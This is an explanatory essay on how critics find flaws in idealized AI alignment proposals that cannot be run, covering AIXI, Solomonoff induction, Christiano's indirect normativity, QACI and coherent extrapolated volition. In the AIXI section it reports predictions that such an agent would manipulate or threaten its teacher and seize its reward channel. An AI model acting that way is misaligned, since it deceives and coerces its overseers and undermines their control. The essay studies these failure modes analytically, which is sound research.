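# Finding flaws in AI alignment proposals that cannot be run

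## What an unrunnable alignment proposal is, and what counts as a flaw in one

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced artificial intelligence do what its designers intend, and let them correct it when it does not. Many proposals in the field are procedures that engineers can try out on an existing model. Others are idealized specifications, which assume resources or abilities that no real system has. Examples include an agent with unlimited computing power, people who deliberate for a simulated eternity, and a debate between players who never miss a good argument. An idealized specification may well be wrong, but nobody can test it by running it, so critics have had to work with thought experiments, proofs, small models, and people or machines that stand in for the ideal reasoner.

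### A chess program too large to run

An early example comes from computer chess. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could play a perfect game. From the current position, it lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on until every line of play has ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line ends because the game is a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backward from these results. A position is won for the side to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. The machine applies this rule back to the current position to find the move to play.

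That description is complete, but no machine could carry it out. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly 1,000 combinations of a move and a reply, and that a typical game lasts about 40 moves a side. That makes $10^{120}$ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. (The division actually gives more than $10^{106}$, but either figure is impossibly long.) He then described an imperfect method that a computer could run, which looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn, plus small corrections for mobility and pawn structure. Forty-seven years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. To get that far, programmers needed new ideas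 such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches of the tree that cannot change the choice of move.

Unbounded analysis is working out how a program would behave if it had unphysically large computing power. The online article *Unbounded analysis* uses the perfect chess player as its central case. The work needs only pencil and paper, and Shannon did a little of it himself. Suppose the rules of chess let a player pass. White can then get at least a draw from the opening position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the position White just had. Since White had no winning move there, neither does Black. This argument proves a fact about perfect play without any search. Critics of unrunnable proposals seek the same kind of knowledge.

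The perfect chess program is impractical only because it needs too much computation. It would finish on a big enough computer with enough time. Other proposals are uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate exactly what they prescribe, however much time and memory it has. And some are not fully defined, which is easy to overlook when the text is full of symbols. *Unbounded analysis* gives an imaginary example. A philosopher proposes that a chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move, writes this goodness as a Greek letter, and analyses an agent that knows it perfectly. A programmer who tries to build the program gets the board on the screen and puts in random numbers where the goodness should go, but could never finish even with a larger computer, because the proposal contains no procedure for computing the goodness.

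### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

The standard uncomputable example is a rule for prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Take a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program, and write the programs as strings of bits. In the notation of Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, the Solomonoff prior of a string of data $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,x \sqsubseteq U(p)} 2^{-|p|}$$

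The weight of a string $x$ is the sum of the weights of all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$ (counting only the part of each program that the machine has to read). Each program's weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so short explanations of the data dominate. The predicted probability of a given next symbol is the weight of $x$ with that symbol added, divided by the weight of $x$. If the data come from any computable source, random or not, these predictions converge to the correct probabilities with probability 1.

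Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method identifies them all in advance. We can therefore run more and more programs for longer and longer and watch the total climb toward $M(x)$ without ever knowing how far it still has to go. A cleverer algorithm would not get around this. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no predictor can be both computable and reliable on every computable sequence. If such a predictor existed, we could build a sequence by running it at each step and choosing a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence would be computable because the predictor is, but the predictor would never converge on it.

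The computer scientist Marcus Hutter added decisions to Solomonoff's predictions, and called the resulting agent AIXI. It lives for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its decision rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

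The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is over every program $q$ that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far and would go on to produce one particular future. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the world works, with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that conflict with the history. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. The rest of the formula works back from the end of the agent's life to the present, alternately averaging over what the world might send and picking the best action. This is the structure of Shannon's method for chess, except that AIXI takes a weighted average over the responses of an unknown world instead of the minimum over the replies of a hostile opponent.

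A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right value, though nobody can tell when they have settled. Hutter described AIXI's actions as limit computable when its lifetime is fixed and finite. Leike and Hutter then proved that AIXI with an infinite future, under the original definition of the value of a plan, is not even limit computable. Part of the problem is that when two actions are exactly equally good, sometimes no finite computation can establish that they are equal, even though it makes no difference which one the agent takes. Their repair (a change to a proposal meant to remove a known flaw) was to accept any action within a small margin of the best and to define value recursively, which makes the resulting agent limit computable.

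Hutter offered AIXI as a theory of intelligence, not as a safety measure, but it became the standard target for critics of idealized designs. Once someone fixes the machine $U$, the lifetime and the sets of possible actions and percepts, the formula determines everything the agent does except how it breaks ties. A bad choice of $U$ can ruin the agent's behaviour. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible and named uncomputability as its major drawback.

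Hutter pointed out that because AIXI is completely formal, mathematicians can analyse how it would behave in society, and he offered some guesses. It would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. It would probably not hack its own reward system, as a person might take drugs, since an early death would reduce its reward in the long run. *Unbounded analysis* takes the view that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward channel. Both guesses are about the same formula, so the disagreement has a right answer. The paper treats AIXI as a turning point because nobody could answer the criticism by saying they had meant something else.

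*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report which Hutter co-wrote, still calls the AIXI framework today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit. It also lists the framework's shortcomings, including that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong thing to measure if one cares about this world.

### Whether the criticism is worth the trouble

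The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued for work on unbounded problems in a 2015 post, *MIRI's Approach*. Its researchers looked for problems they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example is programming a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Nobody knew how to write this program, and more hardware would not help, because the missing piece is a concept. AIXI's method does not supply that concept, because its hypotheses are sealed programs that output predicted observations and rewards, and the agent has no way to look inside one and count the carbon atoms.

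The favourite historical parallel is Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 argument that no arrangement of gears could ever play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Poe lacked the idea of a search tree, and more gears would not have made up for that.

The logic is hard to fault, within its limits. A program that solves a problem on an ordinary computer would also solve it on an unlimited one, so if nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. A critic can therefore conclude that faster chips will not remove a flaw that remains even with unlimited computing power.

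But this argument only covers solutions that somebody can write down. Engineers train neural networks to do things that nobody could have specified, and MIRI granted that researchers were advancing such networks without a theory of why they worked. It answered that trial and error is too dangerous for a machine smarter than its testers. The post illustrates this with a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell had a genetic algorithm design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead produced a radio receiver that picked up and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated circuit board with no radio waves would never have revealed this. The experiment is a good warning about tests, and equally about analysis on paper, which also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of.

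*Unbounded analysis* favors the method but says its classic pitfall is that nobody can run the code, so conceptual and factual mistakes are more likely to survive. It adds that results may not carry over to real systems. Proposals that assume unlimited computing also tend to assume that the environment waits while the agent thinks, and that the agent is perfectly separated from the world except for its senses and motors. An author can also lose the hard part of the problem by putting it into a leftover term that nobody can calculate, or by letting an agent simulate its successor exactly. According to the article, one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write.

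Sterkenburg's more basic objection is that the advice to approximate the Solomonoff prior, which its defenders call a gold standard for practical methods, rules out no computable prediction method. For any such method, good or bad, one can pick a universal machine and a set of cutoffs that make it count as an approximation. Genewein and colleagues concede that universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, but they also argue that training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as a resource-limited form of universal compression.

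Sterkenburg's objection weakens the ideal as a guide for builders more than it weakens criticism of the ideal, because a critic only needs a claim definite enough to be false. Whether a flaw in the ideal would also appear in a real system remains in dispute. This probably has to be settled one flaw at a time, by asking whether the failure comes from a goal or structure that a real system might share or from the idealization itself.

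### Four kinds of flaw

The flaws that critics find in unrunnable proposals come in four kinds.

1. Something essential is undefined. The ideal goodness of a chess move is an example, when no procedure for calculating it exists.
2. The claimed result is false under the stated assumptions. Two published proofs held that Solomonoff's predictions converge on every random sequence, and for some versions of the prior they do not.
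3. The result is true, but an assumption fails in the world. AIXI's optimality covers only computable environments, and a world that contains a second AIXI is not one.
4. The ideal is sound but its approximations are not. Solomonoff's predictor is reliable for every computable source, and every program that approximates it loses that property.

The false convergence claim is a clear example because its stated assumptions were never in doubt. Solomonoff's theorem establishes convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The stronger claim was that no exception is random in the standard technical sense of passing every effective test of randomness. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, Hutter and Muchnik (2007) reported that the earlier proofs were erroneous, then constructed a universal prior and a random sequence on which its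 predictions fail to converge. This is a formal counterexample, meaning a case that provably satisfies the assumptions but for which the claimed result is false. It refutes the claim for some universal priors but left open whether the claim holds for others. Hutter and Muchnik also gave a substitute predictor that is not universal but converges on all random sequences.

In the case of AIXI and its twin, the theorem is valid but its assumptions do not match the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons and does not believe that the game is simulating the player. A real machine, however, is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains one consequence. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment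 it considers, so if the environment contains another AIXI, AIXI's hypotheses do not include the true environment.

Flaws of this kind are easy to overstate. The obvious repair is to apply the universal prior to the agent's actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers had usually assumed this fails, without proving it, and they themselves proved it only in part. In a trivial world where the reward copies the action, the prior can fail to learn the pattern, but only if an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence of actions. After a standard normalization, the prior does learn to predict any deterministic environment.

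Putnam's argument implies that approximating an ideal agent loses a guarantee, though the approximations can still be useful. Hutter reports that one practical descendant of AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. But its users cannot cite the theorem about the ideal agent as evidence that the program will behave well in a new environment.

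### The test for an exposed flaw

It is easy to suspect a flaw in a proposal that nobody can run. A method has exposed a flaw only if one can identify a named proposal, a specific failure in it, and a resulting change, withdrawal, or lasting dispute. The convergence claim meets this standard because the counterexample came with a replacement predictor. AIXI's trouble with other agents like itself also meets it, because it led researchers to build versions whose hypotheses include such agents. The philosopher's ideal chess move is instructive but doesn't qualify, because nobody ever proposed it.

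Other researchers' response is the closest available substitute for a failed experiment, which is the reason for requiring that something followed. It is an imperfect substitute because people abandon proposals out of boredom and defend them out of stubbornness, and this test would miss a real flaw that nobody took up. A lasting dispute is also weaker evidence than a withdrawal or a repair, since it may only mean that the proposal was too vague for either side to win.

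## Writing the proposal out in full to find what is undefined

The easiest way to check a proposal that nobody can run is to try to write it as a program, assuming unlimited computing power. Pseudocode is enough, but it must define every quantity it uses rather than rely on an oracle to supply one. Shannon's perfect chess player passes this test, but the philosopher's player, which picks the move with the greatest ideal goodness, fails because nobody has defined ideal goodness.

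The test needs no computer because the programmer gets stuck while writing the code, before there is anything to run. Someone who has learned to recognize when they are stuck in this way can do the test sooner, at a whiteboard.

Some proposals wrongly appear to pass this test. The author may use a symbol, or residual term, for the part that nobody has solved. Or the author may assume the hard part away, which leaves a program that someone could write but that no longer answers the original question.

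### The anvil and the successor

AIXI is as fully written out as an uncomputable agent can be, but its formula places the agent outside its environment. If the agent were a real machine, it might be able to drop an anvil on its own processor. The formula maximizes over every later action, so it assumes that the same undamaged agent will still be choosing after the anvil lands. Some of AIXI's hypotheses may predict that its observations will go blank, but none describes a change to the part that chooses.

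An author could try to patch this by adding a term:

$$\text{value of action } a = \text{expected reward from } a + R(a)$$

Here $R(a)$ stands for the expected utility of every effect of $a$ that alters the agent's processing or destroys its hardware. The new term describes the anvil problem correctly, but nobody knows how to compute it, so the formula no longer specifies an agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the obstacles to describing good reasoning by agents inside their environment, suggests what $R$ would have to cover. Such an agent has to treat itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against each other, and its model of the world has to fit inside that world.

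The successor problem shows the other way a proposal can pass falsely. Suppose an AI wants to build a new version of itself that keeps its present goals. One rule is to simulate the new version exactly, along with the consequences of its actions, and approve it if those consequences are good. With unlimited computing power, somebody could write that program. But an agent that simulates its successor exactly must be larger than the successor, so it could only approve weaker versions of itself. Exact simulation also avoids the interesting question of how an agent could have good reason to trust a mind whose decisions it cannot predict one by one.

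The usual remedy is to turn whatever the shortcut left out into a new requirement. In this case, the agent must approve its successor based on general facts, without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Researchers then considered agents that search for proofs about their successors in first-order logic, with no limit on the length of the search. Even in this setting, which is still very unrealistic, they did not know how to build an agent that would approve a successor like itself. They worked on the problem only on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to build a version that could run.

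### A goal defined by a simulated person

A single symbol can leave the most undefined when it stands for human values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would arrive at the right values, instead of listing them. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write out such a process in full, leaving nothing to interpretation.

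The definition has two main parts. One is a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, found by a brute-force search for the simplest model that fits recorded data about that person. The other is an ideal computer with unlimited memory, as precisely defined as a Turing machine. The modelled person uses the computer for as long as they like. They might first make themselves a pleasant place to live and a community of colleagues, and then work out what an AI ought to do. The process ends by outputting a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. The simulated people can study the AI and make the number depend on how it behaves. The AI only has to reason about how the process would turn out, without running it, much as people can guess what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains.

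Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but he called it the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, which introduced the idea on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise version would let people state their objections concretely.

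The explicit definition exposed a problem that nobody would have run into if the proposal had merely been for the AI to do what a wise person would want after long reflection. If the simulated person accidentally starts a program that never ends, the ideal computer hangs and the process never produces its number. A time limit would prevent that, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run computations of any length. A reader suggested giving the ideal computer an instruction that reports whether a program will ever halt, which no real computer could have.

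A longer dispute concerned what the AI would do before it understood its own goal. Christiano argued that it would know to avoid torturing people, because people can tell that the process would condemn torture, and the AI could follow any reasoning that people can. A critic asked what would happen if the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and began with a brute-force search for data that match it. People would still be confident that the process condemns torture, but an AI with only the formula could not work this out. Christiano's side replied that the AI could borrow people's understanding of one another, or simply ask. The critic doubted that an AI could ask a useful question about torture when nobody had been able to define torture for it. The critic's point seems worth checking against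 any ideal goal of this kind, because a limited machine may learn far more from one definition than from another with exactly the same meaning.

Another critic, in *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, complained that Christiano had formalized only the handing over of the problem and left how to extrapolate a person's values "completely unspecified". That treats the simulated person as a residual term, which is not quite fair. Once the brain model and the computer are fixed, the person's conclusion is a definite mathematical fact, even if nobody can calculate it. The complaint fits the other kind of false pass better, since the definition moves the hard philosophical work where no critic can inspect it.

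The brain model was less secure, and a defender of the approach conceded in the same discussion that it was unclear how to separate the human from the rest of the world. Christiano (2011) had already described this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the universe follows short, deterministic laws, the simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may be mostly a description of the whole universe, in which case the search will have isolated nothing about the person.

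In a later discussion, *Human minds are fragile*, a critic pointed out that a small physical change to a brain can transform a person's moral judgments, so a slightly wrong model might have very different values. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that this sensitivity helps, because wrong models soon make wrong predictions and the data rule them out. The reply also described modelling a person in a box as "mostly superseded", but kept the idea of asking what someone would decide in a favourable environment.

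### Finding a file in the universe

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), in development since 2022, keeps the long reflection, but the mathematics has to locate a file instead of a person. A large random file is a definite string of bits that is unlikely to appear anywhere else by chance.

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a person generates a large random file and reads it. If it contained a message, the person would spend about a week on an answer and save it in a second file with a special signature. In reality the file is noise.
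2. The mathematics treats every possible universe as a computation and locates the random file in it.
3. It replaces the file with a question of the same length, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions, and lets the altered universe run on.
4. It finds the signed answer in that altered future and reads it as a piece of mathematics.
5. The answer may be a scoring function, or it may call for another round, in which the same person at the start of the same week gets a new question and notes from the last round.

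The AI then takes one action that it expects to score well, and stops. That action would probably be to build a better AI.

Leake and Persson, at a research organization called Orthogonal, wrote these steps out in the notation of set theory. The second step took most of the work. "Find the file" is an easy instruction on a laptop, but a universe in the form of a computation has no folders or file names. Their solution uses pairs of programs. Program $f$ takes a state of the universe, $\omega$, and splits it into the file $b$ and everything else, $\tau$. Program $g$ puts a universe back together from $\tau$ and any replacement file $b'$. The pair has to work for every replacement, so applying $f$ to the rebuilt universe must give back $b'$ and $\tau$. In simplified notation, each pair contributes a weight of

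$$K(f,g)\cdot\delta(\omega)\cdot\operatorname*{average}_{b'}\;\frac{S(\omega,\,g(b',\tau))}{\text{running time of } g+\text{running time of } f}$$

$K$ is larger for simpler pairs of programs. $\delta$ is meant to be larger for states closer in time to a reference point, and $S$ measures how much past the original and altered universes share. The formula gives contrived locations less weight but does not exclude them.

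In a companion piece, Leake explains the reasons for these parts through a dialogue in which anime characters build up the definition on a whiteboard. Their first idea is to accept any program that outputs the file when given the universe. But such a program could contain its own copy of the file and ignore the universe, so the definition has to favour simpler programs. Requiring only that $f$ and $g$ undo each other leaves them too much freedom, so the definition also compares pasts. Without a signature, the definition would treat whatever string was easiest to find as the answer. Even with a signature, an AI built later could fill the future with forged answers, so the definition takes only the matches closest in time. The characters also add two files of identifying data, such as a copy of Wikipedia, one from before the random file and one from after it, to favour universes that look like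 ours.

These are specific failures in a named proposal, and each led to a change, so they are good evidence that writing a proposal out exposes flaws. However, the dialogue is a staged explanation, not a record of how Leake found these failures.

### The gaps that remained

Leake and Persson believed that they had filled in most of the critical details, and they were open about several they had not. The signature relies on a hash function that must take a lot of computation, and they list what it should do without supplying one. They were also unsure how to combine the scoring functions that come from different possible locations of the file. They suggest either averaging them or using a bargaining rule that resists threats, and they put a question mark over the equals sign in both definitions. A reader can see exactly where to object, which is an advantage over a proposal written in prose.

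The AI itself appears only as a program that makes good guesses about which action scores highest. This gap is small if we assume unlimited computing power, because the list of possible actions is finite and a machine that could calculate the scores could compare them all.

The evaluator, the function that turns the person's text into mathematics, is a more serious omission. Leake and Persson assume "some formal language" for it. The person's answer must be able to call for later rounds and use the results, so the language apparently has to describe its own evaluation. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define its own truth. For example, the person might write "one more than the value of this answer", which no number satisfies. The evaluator returns nothing for text that fails to evaluate, but somebody still has to define which texts fail.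 One critic proposed a hierarchy of languages in which each level can refer only to those below it. This would probably work, but it would require a separate version of QACI for each level.

However, flaws stay hidden if few people can read the full notation. One reader of the formalization complained that it had a lot of mathematics with little explanation, and could see no purpose for the signatures. Another made flashcards to help people learn the definition. Leake, who has no formal education in mathematics, wrote that barely anyone else was willing to do the work.

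Other criticisms concerned what a finished definition would do. A reader of the dialogue objected that the AI would have to be extremely intelligent before the scheme worked, and would have preferred a system whose abilities people could increase gradually. Orthogonal answered a similar worry by saying that QACI now scores actions instead of whole worlds, so a weaker system could produce something modest, such as written advice. Leake also argues that random mistakes in locating the file should largely cancel out in the average, but that deliberate forgeries by hostile intelligences elsewhere in the space of possible universes might not.

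Leake later described plans for a second version that would drop the random file and identify the user as whatever is interacting with the computer that runs the AI. It is unclear whether Leake finished it. The change would simplify the search, but "whatever is interacting with the computer" needs a definition just as much as "the file" did.

Filling every gap in its definition would still not make QACI safe. AIXI is fully defined, and Hutter expected it to manipulate its teacher. Leake's list of open problems includes one that looking for undefined terms would not have revealed, and a character in the dialogue admits to not having thought of it. The altered universe contains everyone else as well as the person answering the question, and during that week someone in it might launch a dangerous superintelligence, which could then write the answer.

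## Thought experiments about idealized people: coherent extrapolated volition

Finding a problem like that one requires imagining the procedure at work, because checking definitions does not reveal it. Critics can do this even when a proposal is far too vague to write as a program. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed at the institute that later became MIRI.

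Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. A friend who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this fuller sense his volition. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, which he defined as what we would wish under these conditions:

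- We knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were".
- We "had grown up farther together".
- The AI relies on the extrapolation where it converges, and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere".
- Our own wishes also govern how the AI extrapolates them and interprets the result.

The definition involves three operations. Idealizing a person means giving them better knowledge, reasoning or character. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and would be horrified by his plan if he grew into the person he hopes to be, so the murder is not part of his volition. Extrapolating means working out what Fred himself would come to want through such changes, including years of living and arguing with other people. Combining turns billions of volitions into one decision,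 in which a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60 percent.

Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting procedure, which humanity's volition could rewrite or replace. He acknowledged its limits: "This says what I currently want. It doesn't say how to do it."

### Full information and a person's good

Moral philosophers had been idealizing people for over a century. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered defining a man's future good as what he would now desire if he foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Full-information theories define a person's good by what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. In 1979, Richard Brandt developed one that counts only the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure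 to the relevant information.

A simple version has trouble with someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts, because a fully informed version of that person already knows the time and has no desire to look it up. Peter Railton's 1986 theory avoids this by treating the informed self as an advisor. On his account, a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they had full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Connie Rosati called such accounts ideal-advisor theories. The Fred who knows where the diamond is would be a very limited ideal advisor.

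### The advisor who has to know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. His main argument concerns how an advisor could come to know the lives to be compared:

1. The advisor's ranking defines how good each possible life would be for the person, so it must never be wrong.
2. Nobody can judge certain lives without having lived them.
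3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who remembers forty years in a city, for example, cannot find out what it is like to have known only one village.
4. An advisor who remembers each life while living the next will therefore misjudge some of them.
5. An advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But the advisor would then look back from a standpoint very unlike the ones from which those lives were lived, and might go mad.
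6. So no advisor can rank all the lives correctly.

The first premise is the easiest to reject. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* notes that the argument fails if the advisor may sometimes err, and that demanding perfection would rule out any ethical system. A utilitarian, for example, might have to decide what to do about a bomb that explodes only if a certain program halts, and no general method can determine whether a program halts. One reader objected that some lives are easy to compare anyway, since a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by baboons. Gwern replied that solving one easy case of the halting problem doesn't refute Turing. The reply is logically fair, but an AI that acts only on clear and widely shared wishes may need only the easy comparisons.

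Sobel also considered an advisor who did get through all this. Having known a far better existence, the advisor might see ordinary life as we might see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Sobel worried that this verdict would reflect how far the person's life falls below the advisor's, rather than how well it goes for the person living it.

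### The advisor who becomes someone else

Rosati's 1995 objections concern the advisor's character. According to a review by Norlin (1995), Rosati starts from the premise that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. But to understand every option fully, the advisor needs emotional capacities that the person may lack. For example, a person without much empathy might freely tell friends what he thinks is wrong with them. The advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort to understand what this does to them, and so may want the person to stop. The person, who lacks that empathy, may have no reason to care what the advisor wants.

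Her second argument is that the idea of such an advisor is incoherent. Suppose someone could spend their life either attending closely to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them. The choice also determines which sensibilities they will keep. To appreciate either life fully, a person must already have a certain character. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that no independent personality remained to prefer one life to the other.

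Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but does not prove that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to accounts that require knowing everything about one's options. An account based on what a person would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing might survive. This does little to help CEV, because Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew.

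*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends full-information theories against Rosati's related argument that these theories identify a person with their current motives and leave out the kind of person they would like to be. Beaulieu responds by counting personal ideals among the motives. CEV already does something similar with its clause about the people we wished we were.

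### An example in which the order of learning matters

J. David Velleman had raised a different problem in 1988, in a paper on Brandt's definition of "good". No human can know everything, so asking what Fred would want if he knew everything means asking about a Fred with a different mind. Many different changes to his mind could give him that knowledge, and what he would want might depend on which change was made.

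For example, suppose Maria must choose between a monastery and life in a large family. Her preference is a number, positive if she prefers the monastery and negative if she prefers the family. She starts at 0, indifferent between them. A teacher gives her a vivid sense of both lives, one after the other. The first moves her 4 points toward it. She then judges the second by the standards of the first, so the second moves her only 2 points toward it.

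- Monastery first: $0 + 4 - 2 = +2$, and she chooses the monastery.
- Family first: $0 - 4 + 2 = -2$, and she chooses the family.

Both Marias have learned exactly the same things, and more lessons do not make them agree. If the teacher keeps alternating between the two lives, and each lesson has half the effect of the one before, one Maria settles at about +2.7 and the other at about −2.7.

The example refutes the premise that full information picks out a single set of preferences for each person. It does not challenge the premise that learning improves a choice, and it works only when learning changes what the learner cares about. If Maria had fixed aims and only updated her beliefs by the rules of probability, the order of the evidence would make no difference. Because the numbers are invented, the example shows only that the definition does not guarantee one answer. We would need evidence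 about real people to know whether their preferences would diverge like this on anything important.

Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a related case that does not involve a teacher. You know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married, so your preferences give you no stable standard for choosing.

Yudkowsky had allowed for both problems. He called contradictions like Bykvist's "muddle", and gave the example of someone who would not want a banana after getting one and would complain after not getting one. He called unpredictability in a volition "spread", and said that Fred, educated along different paths, would probably write different AIs. In Maria's case, an AI following CEV is supposed to detect the spread and leave the choice open. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic in general, the young AI should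 shut down or call a programmer. Maria's case is therefore a much bigger problem for a theory that defines her good than for CEV, where it only reduces the number of questions on which the AI would act.

### The objections applied to CEV

Muehlhauser and Williamson asked whether these objections threaten the extrapolation of a single person, which they call Personal CEV. If Personal CEV fails, CEV for all of humanity may fail too. They concentrated on Sobel's objections and found that, at first sight, these carry over. A person's extrapolated volition will vary with the moment the AI starts from, so there will be too many voices. If some lives can be judged only from the inside, the AI seems to need an advisor with amnesia. And an extrapolated person might endorse killing the original person.

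Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss repairing the proposal with a parliament, an idea they adapted from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's version handles uncertainty between ethical theories by assigning each theory delegates, who bargain and vote. For Personal CEV, the AI would simulate many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament. The parliament gives the different versions a way to reach a decision, and no member has to live several lives and forget them. Muehlhauser and Williamson thought that this avoids three of Sobel's objections but perhaps not the one about being better off dead. They also noted that no member would have the experience to compare all the lives, that careless selection might fill the parliament with mad members, and that detailed simulations might be beings to whom we have obligations.

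The repair shifts Maria's problem to the rule for assigning seats. The vote is tied if half the seats go to the Marias who met the monastery first, and the monastery wins if they get 60 percent. The idea of full information doesn't determine what the rule should be. A reader commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when nobody accepts it as the final answer to conflicts between people.

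Their more general defence is that the philosophers wanted to define value, whereas CEV is only a way for an AI to find out about it. A definition has to give an acceptable answer in every case, but a method of finding out can make mistakes and still be useful. This is persuasive, but it requires some fact about value for the method to find. The philosopher David Enoch made a similar point in 2005, in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion of *Against utilitarianism*. You have reason to check your watch's batteries because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and you would not have that reason. Arbital pairs CEV with a theory on which what is right, for a given speaker, is that speaker's extrapolated volition. Someone who accepts both cannot use the defence, because the theory makes the extrapolation a definition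 again.

### An aim that is not an algorithm

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky compared CEV to perfect chess, which a search tree defines even though no computer can calculate it, whereas a philosophy student's advice to make good moves does not define it. CEV was supposed to define helping people in the way the search tree defines perfect chess. The AI builds a model that predicts how a person decides, replaces the person's false beliefs in the model with its own true ones, and runs the model again. For example, if a person mistakes a glass of bleach for water, the original model predicts that they would drink it, and the corrected model predicts that they would ask for water.

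This only works if the model separates what the person wants from what the person believes, and Yudkowsky granted that an accurate model of human decisions would be messy. The 2004 essay describes the step from Fred's brain to Fred's volition as "something complicated", which is a placeholder for the part left unexplained. CEV therefore resembles the student's advice more than the comparison suggests, because it states an aim and describes some features of a good method.

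A stated aim is hard to refute with a thought experiment. When a critic imagines an extrapolation that goes wrong, a defender can always reply that a good extrapolation would not do that. The defender can say this because the aim is vague, but the vagueness also means that the defender has not yet claimed very much.

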